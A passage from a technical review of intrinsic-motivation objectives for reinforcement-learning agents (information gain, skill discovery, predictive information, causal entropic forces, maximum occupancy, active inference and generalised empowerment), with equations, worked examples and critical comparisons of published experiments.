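Little and Sommer compared exploration strategies in 200 random worlds of each of three kinds. In the first kind, any action could lead to any of ten states, and an agent acting at random learned about as much as one using any other strategy. In mazes, an agent that considered only the next step learned no faster than a random one, but planning ten steps ahead helped a great deal because the agent had to travel to reach rooms it knew little about. In the third kind, some actions had one possible outcome and others had two or three equally likely ones,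 and seeking information gain worked better than the alternatives, including counting visits to each state. Little and Sommer then gave the agents navigation and reward-collecting tasks. Only the agents that had planned for information gain were among the best in every kind of world. They had considerable help, though, because Little and Sommer gave every agent the distribution from which they had drawn the worlds.

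### Estimating information gain

With a large neural network, exact information gain is out of reach. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same experience and see where they disagree. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, use the upper bound

$$I(S';\Theta\mid s,a,D)\;\le\;\sum_j\log\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{n,j}^2(s,a)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{n,j}^2$ is the networks' disagreement about component $j$ of the outcome, and $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise in the world.

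The formula assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere, but a television is noisier than its surroundings. If an agent has seen a transition $n$ times and its noise has variance $v$, the networks' disagreement should be roughly $v/n$. When $v$ matches the assumed $\sigma^2$, each term is about $\log(1+1/n)$, regardless of the noise level. But if the television's noise variance is a hundred times $\sigma^2$, the term is about $\log(1+100/n)$, and the agent must watch the screen a hundred times as many times before the bonus falls to the same level. The agent does eventually escape, but it wastes a lot of experience first.

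Hou and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited.

| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
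| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The remote-control problem is worst in the last row. Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least, but it explored less than ensemble disagreement in the version without noise. Its lead under noise is uncertain because Hou and colleagues ran each method only five times, and its results varied by about 15 percentage points. In a larger test, a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, Learning Progress Monitoring did best under both kinds of noise. It reached 1,434 places when one wall flickered at random and 1,340 when an action triggered random images.

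Hou and colleagues also prove that, for constant Gaussian noise, the idealised form of their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that the two reach zero together. This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out a large reward for a transition with a small information gain.

MaxInfoRL still uses a task reward. Sukhija and colleagues add the information bonus and a bonus for random actions to that reward, and tune the weights automatically. The reward is also part of the unknown function the agent learns about. On standard robot simulations, this method beat the same learning algorithm without the information bonus, and the difference was largest where a penalty for strong actions encouraged the agent to do nothing. The results support information gain as an aid to learning a task, but they don't show that it could serve as an agent's only motive.

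### Skills that a network can tell apart

Skill discovery aims for a repertoire of behaviors, whereas curiosity usually produces a single policy that keeps changing as the agent learns. Before it acts, the agent draws a label $z$, and the policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ behaves differently for each label. A skill is the policy with its label fixed. The source variable is the label and the target is the state, so the agent does well if an observer can infer the label from the states it visits.

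Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, known as DIAYN, maximise

$$\mathcal F=I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S)-I(A;Z\mid S)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)+H(A\mid S,Z)$$

The first form expresses the aim that states should reveal the skill and actions should reveal nothing more, because an onlooker cannot see how hard a robot arm grips a cup that doesn't move. The second form is easier to compute. $H(Z)$ measures the variety of labels, which Eysenbach and colleagues fix at its maximum by drawing every label equally often. $H(Z|S)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label once the state is known, and $H(A|S,Z)$ is the randomness of each skill's actions.

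Calculating $H(Z|S)$ exactly would mean averaging over all states and skills, so a network called the discriminator, $q(z|s)$, learns to guess the label from the state. Training then runs as follows:

1. Draw a label $z$ at the start of an episode and keep it until the end.
2. Let the policy act with that label.
3. In each state, give the agent the reward $\log q(z|s)-\log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the label. This is positive if the discriminator does better than a blind guess.
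4. Update the discriminator so that it recognises the skill more reliably.
5. Update the policy so that it earns more of this reward while acting as randomly as it can.

The policy and the discriminator cooperate, because both score better when the skills are easier to recognise. An imperfect discriminator gives only a lower bound on the true mutual information, as with the variational estimate of empowerment.

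Suppose a robot has four skills and each ends up in a different corner of a room. The discriminator always identifies the skill with certainty, so every step in a corner earns $\log_2 1-\log_2\tfrac14=2$ bits. Now suppose the robot lies on the floor and the four skills differ only in the angle of one finger. The discriminator can still identify each skill with certainty, so the robot still earns 2 bits. Both repertoires therefore have the same $I(S;Z)$, which is the maximum for four skills. Walking, running, jumping and climbing would score lower, at 0.64 bits, if the discriminator gave the right label a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, and those probabilities were accurate.

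Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that a slight difference is enough to tell skills apart, and included the action entropy $H(A|S,Z)$ partly for this reason. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will sometimes enter them and become hard to recognise, so the objective favours skills that stay far apart. On an empty grid with two skills, a nearly optimal solution gives each skill half of the floor and makes the border between the halves as short as possible. But the randomness helps only if it moves the agent in ways that can make the discriminator confuse the skills. A robot that can hold its finger still while the rest of its body moves randomly might still make its skills distinguishable using only four finger positions.

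In practice the method found much more than that. With no reward for moving, a simulated two-legged half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips, and a one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. Some skills happened to solve standard tasks, while in others the agent just fell over. Eysenbach and colleagues also found that drawing the labels equally often mattered. Variational Intrinsic Control, the earlier method by Gregor and colleagues, learns how often to draw each label. In their tests it soon drew only a handful, because it gave most of the practice to skills that were already distinctive.

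Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills, or DADS, changes the target from the state to the next state given the current one, $I(S';Z|S)$. It replaces the discriminator with a model $q(s'|s,z)$ that predicts what each skill will do next. As Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) set out in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, the reward is

$$r_t=\log q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,z)-\log\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,z_i)$$

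The first term is high when the skill's effect is predictable, and the second makes the reward low when other skills, drawn at random as $z_1,\dots,z_L$, would have had the same effect. If four skills start from one cell and reliably go north, east, south and west, the two probabilities compared are again 1 and ¼, so the reward for the step is 2 bits.

By contrast, when a robot holds one of four finger positions, its current state already reveals the label, so the next state adds nothing and $I(S';Z|S)$ is zero. DADS therefore favours skills that pass through the same states but lead to different places. The reward only approximates this information, because it averages over all skills equally, including those that would never have reached the current state. The four directions are also still worth 2 bits even if none of them leads anywhere useful. Eysenbach and colleagues propose steering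 DIAYN towards useful skills by showing the discriminator only chosen features, such as the robot's centre of mass, but this means the designer is again choosing the target.

### Readings that vary and stay predictable

Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and the future of a signal. William Bialek and colleagues developed it as a measure for time series in general, and Ay, Der and colleagues applied it to a robot's sensors. For successive readings,

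$$I(S_t;S_{t+1})=H(S_{t+1})-H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t)$$

The source is the robot's present sensor reading and the target is its next one. The first term grows with the variety of the robot's readings, and the second subtracts the variation in the next reading that the present one does not predict.

Suppose a robot has a sensor with four possible readings. If the robot stands still and always gets the same reading, both terms are zero. If the readings change at random, like static on a television, both terms are 2 bits, so the result is also zero. A robot that follows a circuit and gets the four readings in a fixed order scores the full 2 bits. If it departs from that order one time in ten, with the other three readings then equally likely, it scores 1.37 bits. The objective therefore favours behaviour that makes the readings keep changing in a regular way.

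In simulated robots, Ay and colleagues chose control settings that maximised this quantity, and they described the complex behaviour that emerged as exploratory. Little and Sommer call this behaviour stimulation-driven rather than learning-driven. Their own agent gains most by acting where its model is poor, and gains less as the model improves. A robot that maximises predictive information does best where the world is already predictable. Little and Sommer compare the two objectives with how children first inspect a new object and then play with it, and suggest that simply adding the objectives together might produce the same transition.

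The formula for predictive information contains no actions, so it counts variety that the robot creates and variety that it only watches in the same way. A robot parked in front of a lamp that cycles through four colours scores 2 bits without doing anything, although its empowerment over the lamp is zero. Skill discovery doesn't reward watching the lamp either, because the lamp's colour doesn't depend on the skill label.

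### Twenty motives in a simulated fly

Researchers usually test these objectives on different tasks chosen to suit them, which makes comparison difficult. In October 2026 Kutscher and colleagues trained agents on 20 of the objectives under the same conditions and compared the results with real fruit flies. Seven objectives rewarded curiosity, three rewarded the entropy of the states visited, and ten rewarded competency, including empowerment and skill discovery. The study did not include predictive information.

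The agents controlled a detailed simulation of a fly's body. Every tenth of a second, the policy chose one of seven movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. Each agent made 50 million such decisions, without external reward, in arenas with smells and obstacles. The study compared the objectives' formulas using the same 310 features of the fly's senses for each.

The biological data came from Brezovec and colleagues, who had recorded the brains of nine flies walking on a ball in the dark. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher and colleagues put each trained agent on a simulated ball, also without sight or smell, for nine half-hour sessions. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the direction of upcoming turns, first from the agent's internal activity and then from its movement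 alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Left turns | Right turns | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN (skills) | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up (novelty) | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| γ-progress (learning progress) | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| MAX (information gain) | 4 | 18,486 | 50.0% | 92.2% |
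| APT (state entropy) | 252 | 534 | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| DADS (skills) | 23 | 0 | – | – |
| Process empowerment | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Nine of the 20 agents never turned, or turned in only one direction. DIAYN came closest to the flies overall. Its internal activity predicted turns better than its movement did, by about the same ratio as in the flies. Its nine sessions also varied about as widely as the real flies, one of which made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, while another made 27 left and 543 right. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow one fixed strategy while the population covers many.

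This result calls for caution. Each of DIAYN's sessions used a single skill, and the network received that skill's label throughout. The classifier pooled the turns from all nine sessions, so it could do well by recognising which skill was running, if that skill mostly turned one way. The network's inputs for the body's posture and motion also predicted DIAYN's turns with 79.1% accuracy, which leaves little for internal activity to add. A second skill-based method that also kept one skill per session varied much less, so using one skill per session doesn't explain the spread by itself. Some of the variation among the real flies may come from slight differences in how the experimenters mounted them on the ball.

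The study is also weak evidence against the objectives that did badly. Kutscher and colleagues trained each agent only once, simplified several of the methods, and updated the networks that computed the rewards about 245 times during training. When an agent only turns right, the cause may be a poor estimate of information gain or empowerment, and the same agent might behave differently in another run.

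## Can the variety of its own future paths drive an agent?

Empowerment, information gain and skill discovery each measure how much information one variable gives about another, so each needs a source and a target. An alternative is to reward the agent for keeping many different futures open from its present state. The usual measure of this variety is path entropy, the uncertainty over the whole sequence of the agent's future actions and states. If eight futures are possible and equally likely, the path entropy is 3 bits.

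### A force towards more futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have more possible arrangements when they are coiled than when they are straight. Physicists call such a pull an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, applied the idea to whole paths. In place of the arrangements of a molecule, they took all the paths of duration $\tau$ that start from the present state $X_0$:

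$$S_c(X,\tau)=-k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln\Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

$$F(X_0,\tau)=T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}$$

The integral runs over all paths $x(t)$ from the starting state, and $k_B$ is a constant that sets the units. The force $F$ points in the direction that increases path entropy fastest. Its two free parameters are the horizon $\tau$ and a "causal path temperature" $T_c$, which sets the strength of the force. The force is zero if the dynamics are the same everywhere, if the horizon shrinks to zero, or if nothing is random.

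In the simulations, a heat bath supplied the randomness by repeatedly kicking the moving parts. The force is an average of the possible first kicks, weighted toward those that allow more diverse later paths.

A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows, a disc too big to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside. In the last demonstration, two discs in separate compartments pushed down on both ends of a string at the same time, which pulled an object within reach. Interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics and the horizon was long enough. For the cart, the horizon had to exceed the time the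 pole takes to swing through half a circle.

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that this might be a universal model of adaptive behaviour. Four small simulations are weak support for that, and later authors do not agree on what the force maximises. The 2013 formula uses the entropy of whole paths from time 0 to $\tau$, but *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* says that the force maximises the entropy of the final state. These two quantities differ even when the horizon is fixed. On the open floor of the earlier grid, an agent that moves at random for two steps has a path entropy of 4.64 bits, but the entropy of its final position is 3.54 bits.

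The distinction matters because the whole-path version faces an objection. If the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, and each step's entropy depends only on how strong the random kicks are. When the kicks are equally strong everywhere, every starting point has the same path entropy, so the force is zero. Kappen (2013) pointed out in *Comment* that this applies to the particle in the box and the cart with the pole.

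Walls that bounce the particle back don't change its path entropy, because different kicks still lead to different combinations of position and speed. On the grid, a wall lowers path entropy because pushing against it leaves the agent in the same cell as staying put.

Kappen allowed that a force could arise where part of the system is hidden. This might explain the two puzzles with discs, but Wissner-Gross and Freer had not mentioned the condition. In continuous time, path entropy is infinite and makes sense only relative to some reference motion, which they had not specified. The objection would not apply to the entropy of the final state, which is a different quantity from the one they defined. That entropy depends on how far the dynamics spread the kicks apart, and an upright pole spreads them quickly.

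Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, added that the main relations between force and entropy had appeared a decade earlier, and called the claim about maximising the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

### Two states and a choice

Unlike a particle kicked at random by a heat bath, an agent can choose how randomly to move, and where. According to *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), entropy on a branching tree is highest when every path that reaches the last level is equally probable. Choosing each branch with equal probability at every fork does not generally achieve this.

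Suppose an agent in state A can stay there or go to state B, and from B it must return to A. If it chooses between staying and leaving with equal probability, each choice at A has 1 bit of entropy and the forced return has none. The agent spends two thirds of its time at A, so it averages 0.667 bits per step. If it stays with probability 0.618 instead, each choice has only 0.959 bits, but the agent spends 72.4% of its time at A and averages 0.694 bits per step.

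Counting the paths shows that this is the maximum. From A there are 2 paths of one step, 3 of two steps, 5 of three and 8 of four. In the long run each extra step multiplies the number of paths by 1.618, and $\log_2 1.618$ is 0.694. Under the best policy, a two-step trip to B and back has probability 0.382, the same as staying at A twice ($0.618^2$), so all paths of the same length that start and end at A are equally likely. When the agent chose evenly, it made too many trips to B, where it has no choice. The long-run entropy per step is called the entropy rate, and Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is the corresponding rate for a dynamical system.

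### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, built a general theory on this idea. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent chooses its policy to make its future actions and states as varied as possible. Food and safety matter only because an agent that starves or is eaten has no future paths.

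To decide how to measure variety, they set four conditions on the gain $C(p)$ that an agent gets from a step with probability $p$:

- The gain depends only on $p$.
- Less probable steps bring a larger gain.
- The gain changes smoothly with $p$.
- The expected gain from a two-step path equals the expected gain from the first step plus the expected gain from the second.

Only $C(p)=-k\ln p$, with $k$ positive, meets all four conditions, and its average is entropy. The last condition rules out alternatives such as $1-p$, which satisfies the other three. With that choice, one toss of a fair coin gives an average gain of 1/2, so two tosses should give 1. But each sequence of two tosses has probability 1/4 and gives a gain of only 3/4. The logarithm avoids this mismatch because it turns the product of the probabilities along a path into a sum.

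If the aim is occupancy and occupancy should add up over time, the theorem determines which measure to use. It does not establish whether an agent should aim for occupancy at all.

The value of a state under policy $\pi$ is the discounted entropy that the agent expects from then on:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right]$$

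The weight $\alpha$ applies to the randomness of the agent's own choices, and $\beta$ to the randomness of what the world does next, so $\beta$ has no effect in a world without chance. The four conditions give both kinds of randomness the same weight. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then let the weights differ, and in most of their experiments they set $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, so that only the randomness of the agent's choices counts.

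Because this is a discounted sum, a Bellman equation gives the best possible value:

$$V^*(s)=\alpha\ln\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')}{\alpha}\right)$$

The best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to its term in the sum:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\frac{\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')}{\alpha}\right)$$

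The agent is thus more likely to choose an action if its result is uncertain (when $\beta$ is positive) or if it leads to states with a varied future. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution. A program finds it by setting the value of every state to zero, computing the right-hand side for each, and repeating with the new values until they settle. In the two-state world, the agent stays at A with probability 0.57 if $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.61 if $\gamma=0.9$, and this probability approaches 0.618 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

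Much of the agent's goal-directed behaviour comes from avoiding terminal states. A dead agent, or one with an empty battery, has only one available action, staying as it is, so its value is zero. Suppose that one action kills the agent and another leads to a future worth 10 nats after discounting. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the agent picks the fatal action about once in 22,000 times. An agent low on energy therefore heads almost straight for food, while a well-fed one wanders. In open space with nothing to limit or endanger the agent, the best policy is an ordinary random walk.

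The theory also depends on counting the actions available in each state. Reinforcement learning often uses a relative measure, which scores how close a policy comes to choosing evenly among the available actions. A dead agent scores as well as a live one on this measure, because with only one action its choices always count as even. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an agent with this objective in a grid world, where it walked at random and soon died.

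### Why entropy adds up and mutual information does not

The Bellman equation works because the entropy of a path is the sum of the expected entropies of its steps. The mutual information between a whole path of actions and a whole path of states doesn't split up in this way, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show with a two-step example. An agent's first action is fixed, and chance then puts the agent in one of two rooms. In one room it chooses between two actions with equal probability, and in the other it always takes a third.

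The second action reveals which room was picked at random, so the full list of actions carries 1 bit of information about the room. The step-by-step sum leaves out this bit because the first action was fixed and the second step is calculated with the room already known.

Computing empowerment requires solving a separate problem for each state, up to a chosen horizon. Path entropy instead links each state's value to its neighbours' values, and it needs a discount factor but no horizon.

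This argument applies to the total mutual information between paths. The directed information that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use for closed-loop empowerment is also a sum over steps, and it leaves out the extra bit in the example when the policy depends only on the current state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative $\beta$ would give an additive approximation to empowerment by rewarding varied actions and penalising unpredictable results.

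### Rooms, cats and a dancing pole

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their agent mainly with one that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. In most tests they made the rewarded agent act at random some of the time, at a rate that gave both agents about the same lifespan.

The first arena had four connected rooms of 25 cells each, with food in a corner of every room. Each step used one unit of energy, from a maximum of 100. In a run of 50,000 steps where a meal restored 10 units, the maximum occupancy agent entered all four rooms, and with larger meals it visited every cell. The rewarded agent spent most of its life near one food source, even though it chose actions at random 45% of the time. A random walker died before it had explored much of the arena.

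In another version, any action the agent took in one room moved it to a random neighbouring cell, so the room was like a noisy television that the agent could walk into. A larger $\beta$ drew the agent into this room, but a larger $\gamma$ kept it out because an agent that looks far ahead avoids places where it can't reliably get to food.

The agent next played a mouse, with a cat that tended to move towards it. The mouse often led the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled in both directions about equally often, whereas up to 90% of the rewarded agent's circuits were clockwise. In another task, the agent controlled a cart carrying a pole and died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. The maximum occupancy agent kept swinging the pole from side to side, while the rewarded agent held it nearly upright, where it was safest. A simulated four-legged robot, whose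 policy and values came from neural networks, learned to stand, walk, jump and spin, while the rewarded robot spent long periods almost still.

So path entropy can produce lively and apparently purposeful behaviour without a task, at least where the agent can die. It also produces more variety than a survival reward, which is less surprising because it maximises variety. The algorithm isn't new. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that with $\beta=0$ their objective matches that of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, an established method, with the task reward set to zero. Their contribution is to show how much behaviour remains without that reward.

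In one experiment, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time with $\beta=0$ and almost all the time with $\beta=1$. The pet's position was part of the agent's state, so a wandering pet added to the agent's own score, and the agent would have done the same for a ball that rolled around at random. This is a reason to doubt Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' description of the behaviour as a basic form of altruism.

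### Preferring some states to others

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, starts from almost the opposite idea. Living things have to keep their temperature, water and energy within narrow limits. An active inference agent therefore has a built-in distribution $P(o)$ over the observations it prefers, and looks for a policy with low expected free energy:

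$$G_\pi=\sum_t\Big(D_{KL}\big(Q(o_t\mid\pi)\,\big\|\,P(o_t)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{Q(s_t\mid\pi)}\big[H(P(o_t\mid s_t))\big]\Big)$$

Here $Q$ is what the agent predicts will happen if it follows policy $\pi$. The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, is high in places where the agent's senses reveal little about the state of the world. An agent that minimises both stays close to what it prefers and favours places where its senses reveal more.

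The preferred distribution works much like a reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that when the agent sees the full state and nothing is random, minimising discounted free energy is the same as maximising a reward of $\ln q(s')$, where $q(s')$ is the preferred probability of the next state. If the agent prefers all living states equally, it only tries to survive. They also prove that its best policy is deterministic, apart from ties. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, replies that whether the policy is deterministic depends on the version of the theory. A fuller version also rewards the entropy of the agent's distribution over policies, so the agent would keep some variety in its behaviour.

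In 2021, Rhinehart and colleagues proposed a different way for an agent to seek order. Their agent has no preferred states. It learns a model to estimate the entropy of the states it visits, and it acts to minimise that entropy. In a still room that it already knows, it has no reason to do anything. In a changing world that it can only partly see, it has to find moving objects and control them, because objects it can't predict add to the entropy. Maximising and minimising entropy can therefore both lead to purposeful behaviour, but maximising it requires dangers that could cut the agent's future short, and minimising it requires disturbances that the agent can calm.

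### Comparing the theories directly

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran empowerment and active inference agents in the four rooms and on the cart. With a horizon of five steps, the empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, both agents kept the pole nearly upright. Kiefer objected that these agents could see the whole state, so the ambiguity term in active inference had no effect, and that the experiments mostly left out state entropy.

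Mylonas and Moreno-Bote answered the first half of this objection in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (September 2026) by hiding part of the world from their agents. The agents lived on a grid of 25 cells, with food sources in two opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and an agent could find out whether a source was full only by standing on it. Between visits, it kept an estimate of the probability that each source was full, which it updated with Bayes' rule. An agent could hold up to 30 units of energy. Each step used one unit, and a meal restored 15.

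The maximum occupancy agent reached both sources in 94% of its episodes. The deterministic version of active inference settled at one source. The empowerment agent did too, but it looked only five steps ahead, and the other source's corner was eight steps away. The test therefore can't show what the empowerment agent would do if it looked far enough ahead to reach both.

Active inference also has a parameter $d$, which sets how strictly the agent follows the policy with the lowest expected free energy. As Mylonas and Moreno-Bote raised $d$ from 0.5 to 10, the agent's average lifespan rose from 539 to 4,883 steps, while the entropy of the cells it visited fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. The most informative comparison is at $d=0.8$, where the two kinds of agent lived about equally long and their policies were about equally random.

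| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference at $d=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

Equally random choices thus produced quite different lives. The active inference agent hovered around the food, and the maximum occupancy agent travelled.

These figures depend on the free energy assigned to death in the active inference agent. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave zero energy a preferred probability of one in a million, which implies a free energy of about 1,382 for a dead agent. They used 100 instead, which corresponds to a preferred probability of 37%, because the agent then both survived and explored. With 1,382, it lived far longer but stayed in a much smaller part of the grid. With a free energy of zero for death, it rated being nearly dead above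 being well fed at low and moderate values of $d$. Using 100 probably helps active inference in a comparison of exploration, but it means that the tested agent's preferences differ from the ones they specified.

The study kept $\beta=0$, so the second half of Kiefer's objection still applies. Both comparisons also come from the research group behind maximum occupancy, which assessed the agents largely by variety. Active inference with a high $d$ would win easily on lifespan alone.

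### Why should death count as zero?

Kiefer's main criticism is that an agent that sought entropy for its own sake should find death attractive. A maximum occupancy agent avoids death because its designers model death as a state with one action and no entropy. In the physical world, he argues, death raises entropy, because the boundary between the body and its surroundings breaks down and the body's matter can then be arranged in far more ways.

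On his account, the agent survives because the model assumes a fixed division of the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states. He regards this as a hidden constraint of a kind that is explicit in active inference. In active inference, an agent must keep producing evidence for a model in which it exists, so it avoids states far from its preferred ones.

A defender could answer that the principle concerns the entropy of a particular agent's paths, not of the universe. With $\beta=0$, only the agent's choices count, so a decaying body adds nothing. This answer works for most of the published experiments, but it means accepting that someone has to define what the agent is and which events are its actions. It is less convincing when $\beta$ is positive, because state entropy then counts too, and a dead agent scores zero only because the model represents all the ways a body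 can decay as one unchanging state.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely accept the comparison. They describe both theories as combining a pressure to keep options open with a pressure to stay alive. The pressure to stay alive comes from stated preferences in active inference and from terminal states in maximum occupancy.

### The dark room and the grand roulette

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* gives a paradox for each of these theories. In the dark room paradox, a person wants only to stay close to the states that keep the body in balance. If the room has food, water and shelter, the person should go in and never come out, because anything outside could only push them away from those states. A supporter of active inference can reply that this holds only for someone who prefers dark rooms, and that a person whose preferred distribution includes daylight and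 company would leave. But then their preferences explain why people leave, and the theory has to explain where those preferences come from.

The corresponding problem for maximum occupancy is the grand roulette, in which a gambler finds a roulette table with a vast number of possible bets. Choosing evenly among 1,000 bets yields about 10 bits per spin, while choosing evenly among four exits at a crossroads yields 2. Under this objective, the gambler should therefore play forever, taking breaks for food and sleep only if the casino doesn't provide them. Setting $\beta=0$ protects against a noisy television, where the variety comes from the world, but it doesn't help here because the variety comes from the gambler's own choices.

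The gambler is stuck because the principle counts actions as different even when they have the same effect. Suppose the agent in the two-state world gets a second, identical button for going to B. Its best probability of staying at A falls from 0.618 to 0.5, and its entropy rate rises from 0.694 to 1 bit per step, although it can't reach any new states. An empowerment agent would gain nothing from the extra button.

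## What must a designer choose when a motive measures information transmission?

An empowerment agent gains nothing from a duplicate button because its score depends on how much its actions reveal about a later outcome. To define such a score, the designer must choose a source and a target. Shah and Tiomkin (2026) argue in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* that this choice limits in advance what the agent perceives and how it acts. For instance, when the lamps were the target, the agent choosing between two rooms ignored the tones. Shah and Tiomkin also regard mutual information as at best a proxy for properties of the system itself, such as its stability. They criticize researchers for basing these objectives on their own beliefs about how an intelligent agent should behave.

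If the objection about variables is right, changing the variables should change the behaviour. Shah and Tiomkin's experiments compare whole objectives, so they don't isolate this effect. A paper Tiomkin co-wrote two years earlier comes closer to isolating it.

### One formula, three objectives

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, whose final version appeared in 2024, Tiomkin, Nemenman, Polani and Tishby let the source and the target each cover a stretch of time:

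$$\mathcal{C}^{T_e,T_a,\Delta T}(x_0)=\max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{T_a-1}\mid x_0)} I(X_{T_a+\Delta T},\dots,X_{T_e};\,A_0,\dots,A_{T_a-1}\mid x_0)$$

They call this generalised empowerment. Starting from state $x_0$, the agent acts for $T_a$ steps. After a gap of $\Delta T$ steps, it observes every state up to step $T_e$, the horizon. With a horizon of 500 steps, three settings give three different objectives:

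| Objective | Length of action $T_a$ | Gap $\Delta T$ | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary empowerment | 500 | 0 | All 500 actions | State 500 |
| Controlled Lyapunov exponents | 1 | 499 | First action | State 500 |
| One-kick causal entropic forces | 1 | 0 | First action | States 1 to 500 |

A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a tiny disturbance grows or shrinks in one direction. The controlled version includes only disturbances that the agent's actions can cause. It is defined over an infinite time horizon, so any real calculation gives an approximation.

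The third objective resembles the causal entropic forces of Wissner-Gross and Freer, but it counts only the variety that an observer could trace to the agent's first action, not variety caused by random disturbances.

### From small pushes to bits

All three objectives come out of the same calculation, which assumes that the actions and the noise are small:

1. Follow the system forward from $x_0$ with no action and no noise.
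2. At each step along this path, find the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that describes how a small change in one state alters the next.
3. Multiply the Jacobians together to find how an action at step $r$ affects the state at a later step $s$: $\;\partial x_s/\partial a_r = J(x_{s-1})\cdots J(x_{r+1})\,g(x_r)$, where $g$ describes how the action enters the motion.
4. Arrange these effects in a sensitivity matrix, with a row for each observed state and a column for each action.
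5. Find the singular values $\rho_i$ of the relevant part of the matrix. Each belongs to one independent pattern of pushes and measures how strongly the system amplifies it.
6. Divide a power budget $P$ among these patterns by water-filling, and add up the information that each one carries.

Ordinary empowerment uses the row for the last state. The one-kick version uses the column for the first action, and the controlled Lyapunov version uses the block where that row and column cross.

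In the last step, the gain of each pattern is $g_i=\rho_i^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the sensor noise. (The published formula has $\rho_i$ instead of $\rho_i^2$, but the square is the standard result for a Gaussian channel.) Water-filling gives pattern $i$ the share $P_i=\max(0,\,\mu-1/g_i)$, which is zero for patterns with a very low gain. The level $\mu$ is chosen so that the shares add up to $P$.

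A pendulum 1 metre long with a mass of 1 kilogram illustrates what the matrix contains. Suppose a brief push changes its speed by 0.1 radians per second. If the pendulum was balancing upright, half a second later the push has shifted its angle by 0.073 radians and its speed by 0.25 radians per second. If it was hanging at rest, the push has shifted its angle by only 0.032 radians and its speed by almost nothing. If a radian and a radian per second count equally, the upright pendulum is about eight times as sensitive to the push.

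The method needs only the dynamics near the path and does not require listing action sequences. An ordinary computer can find the singular values of a matrix with a few hundred rows and columns.

### Three routes to the top

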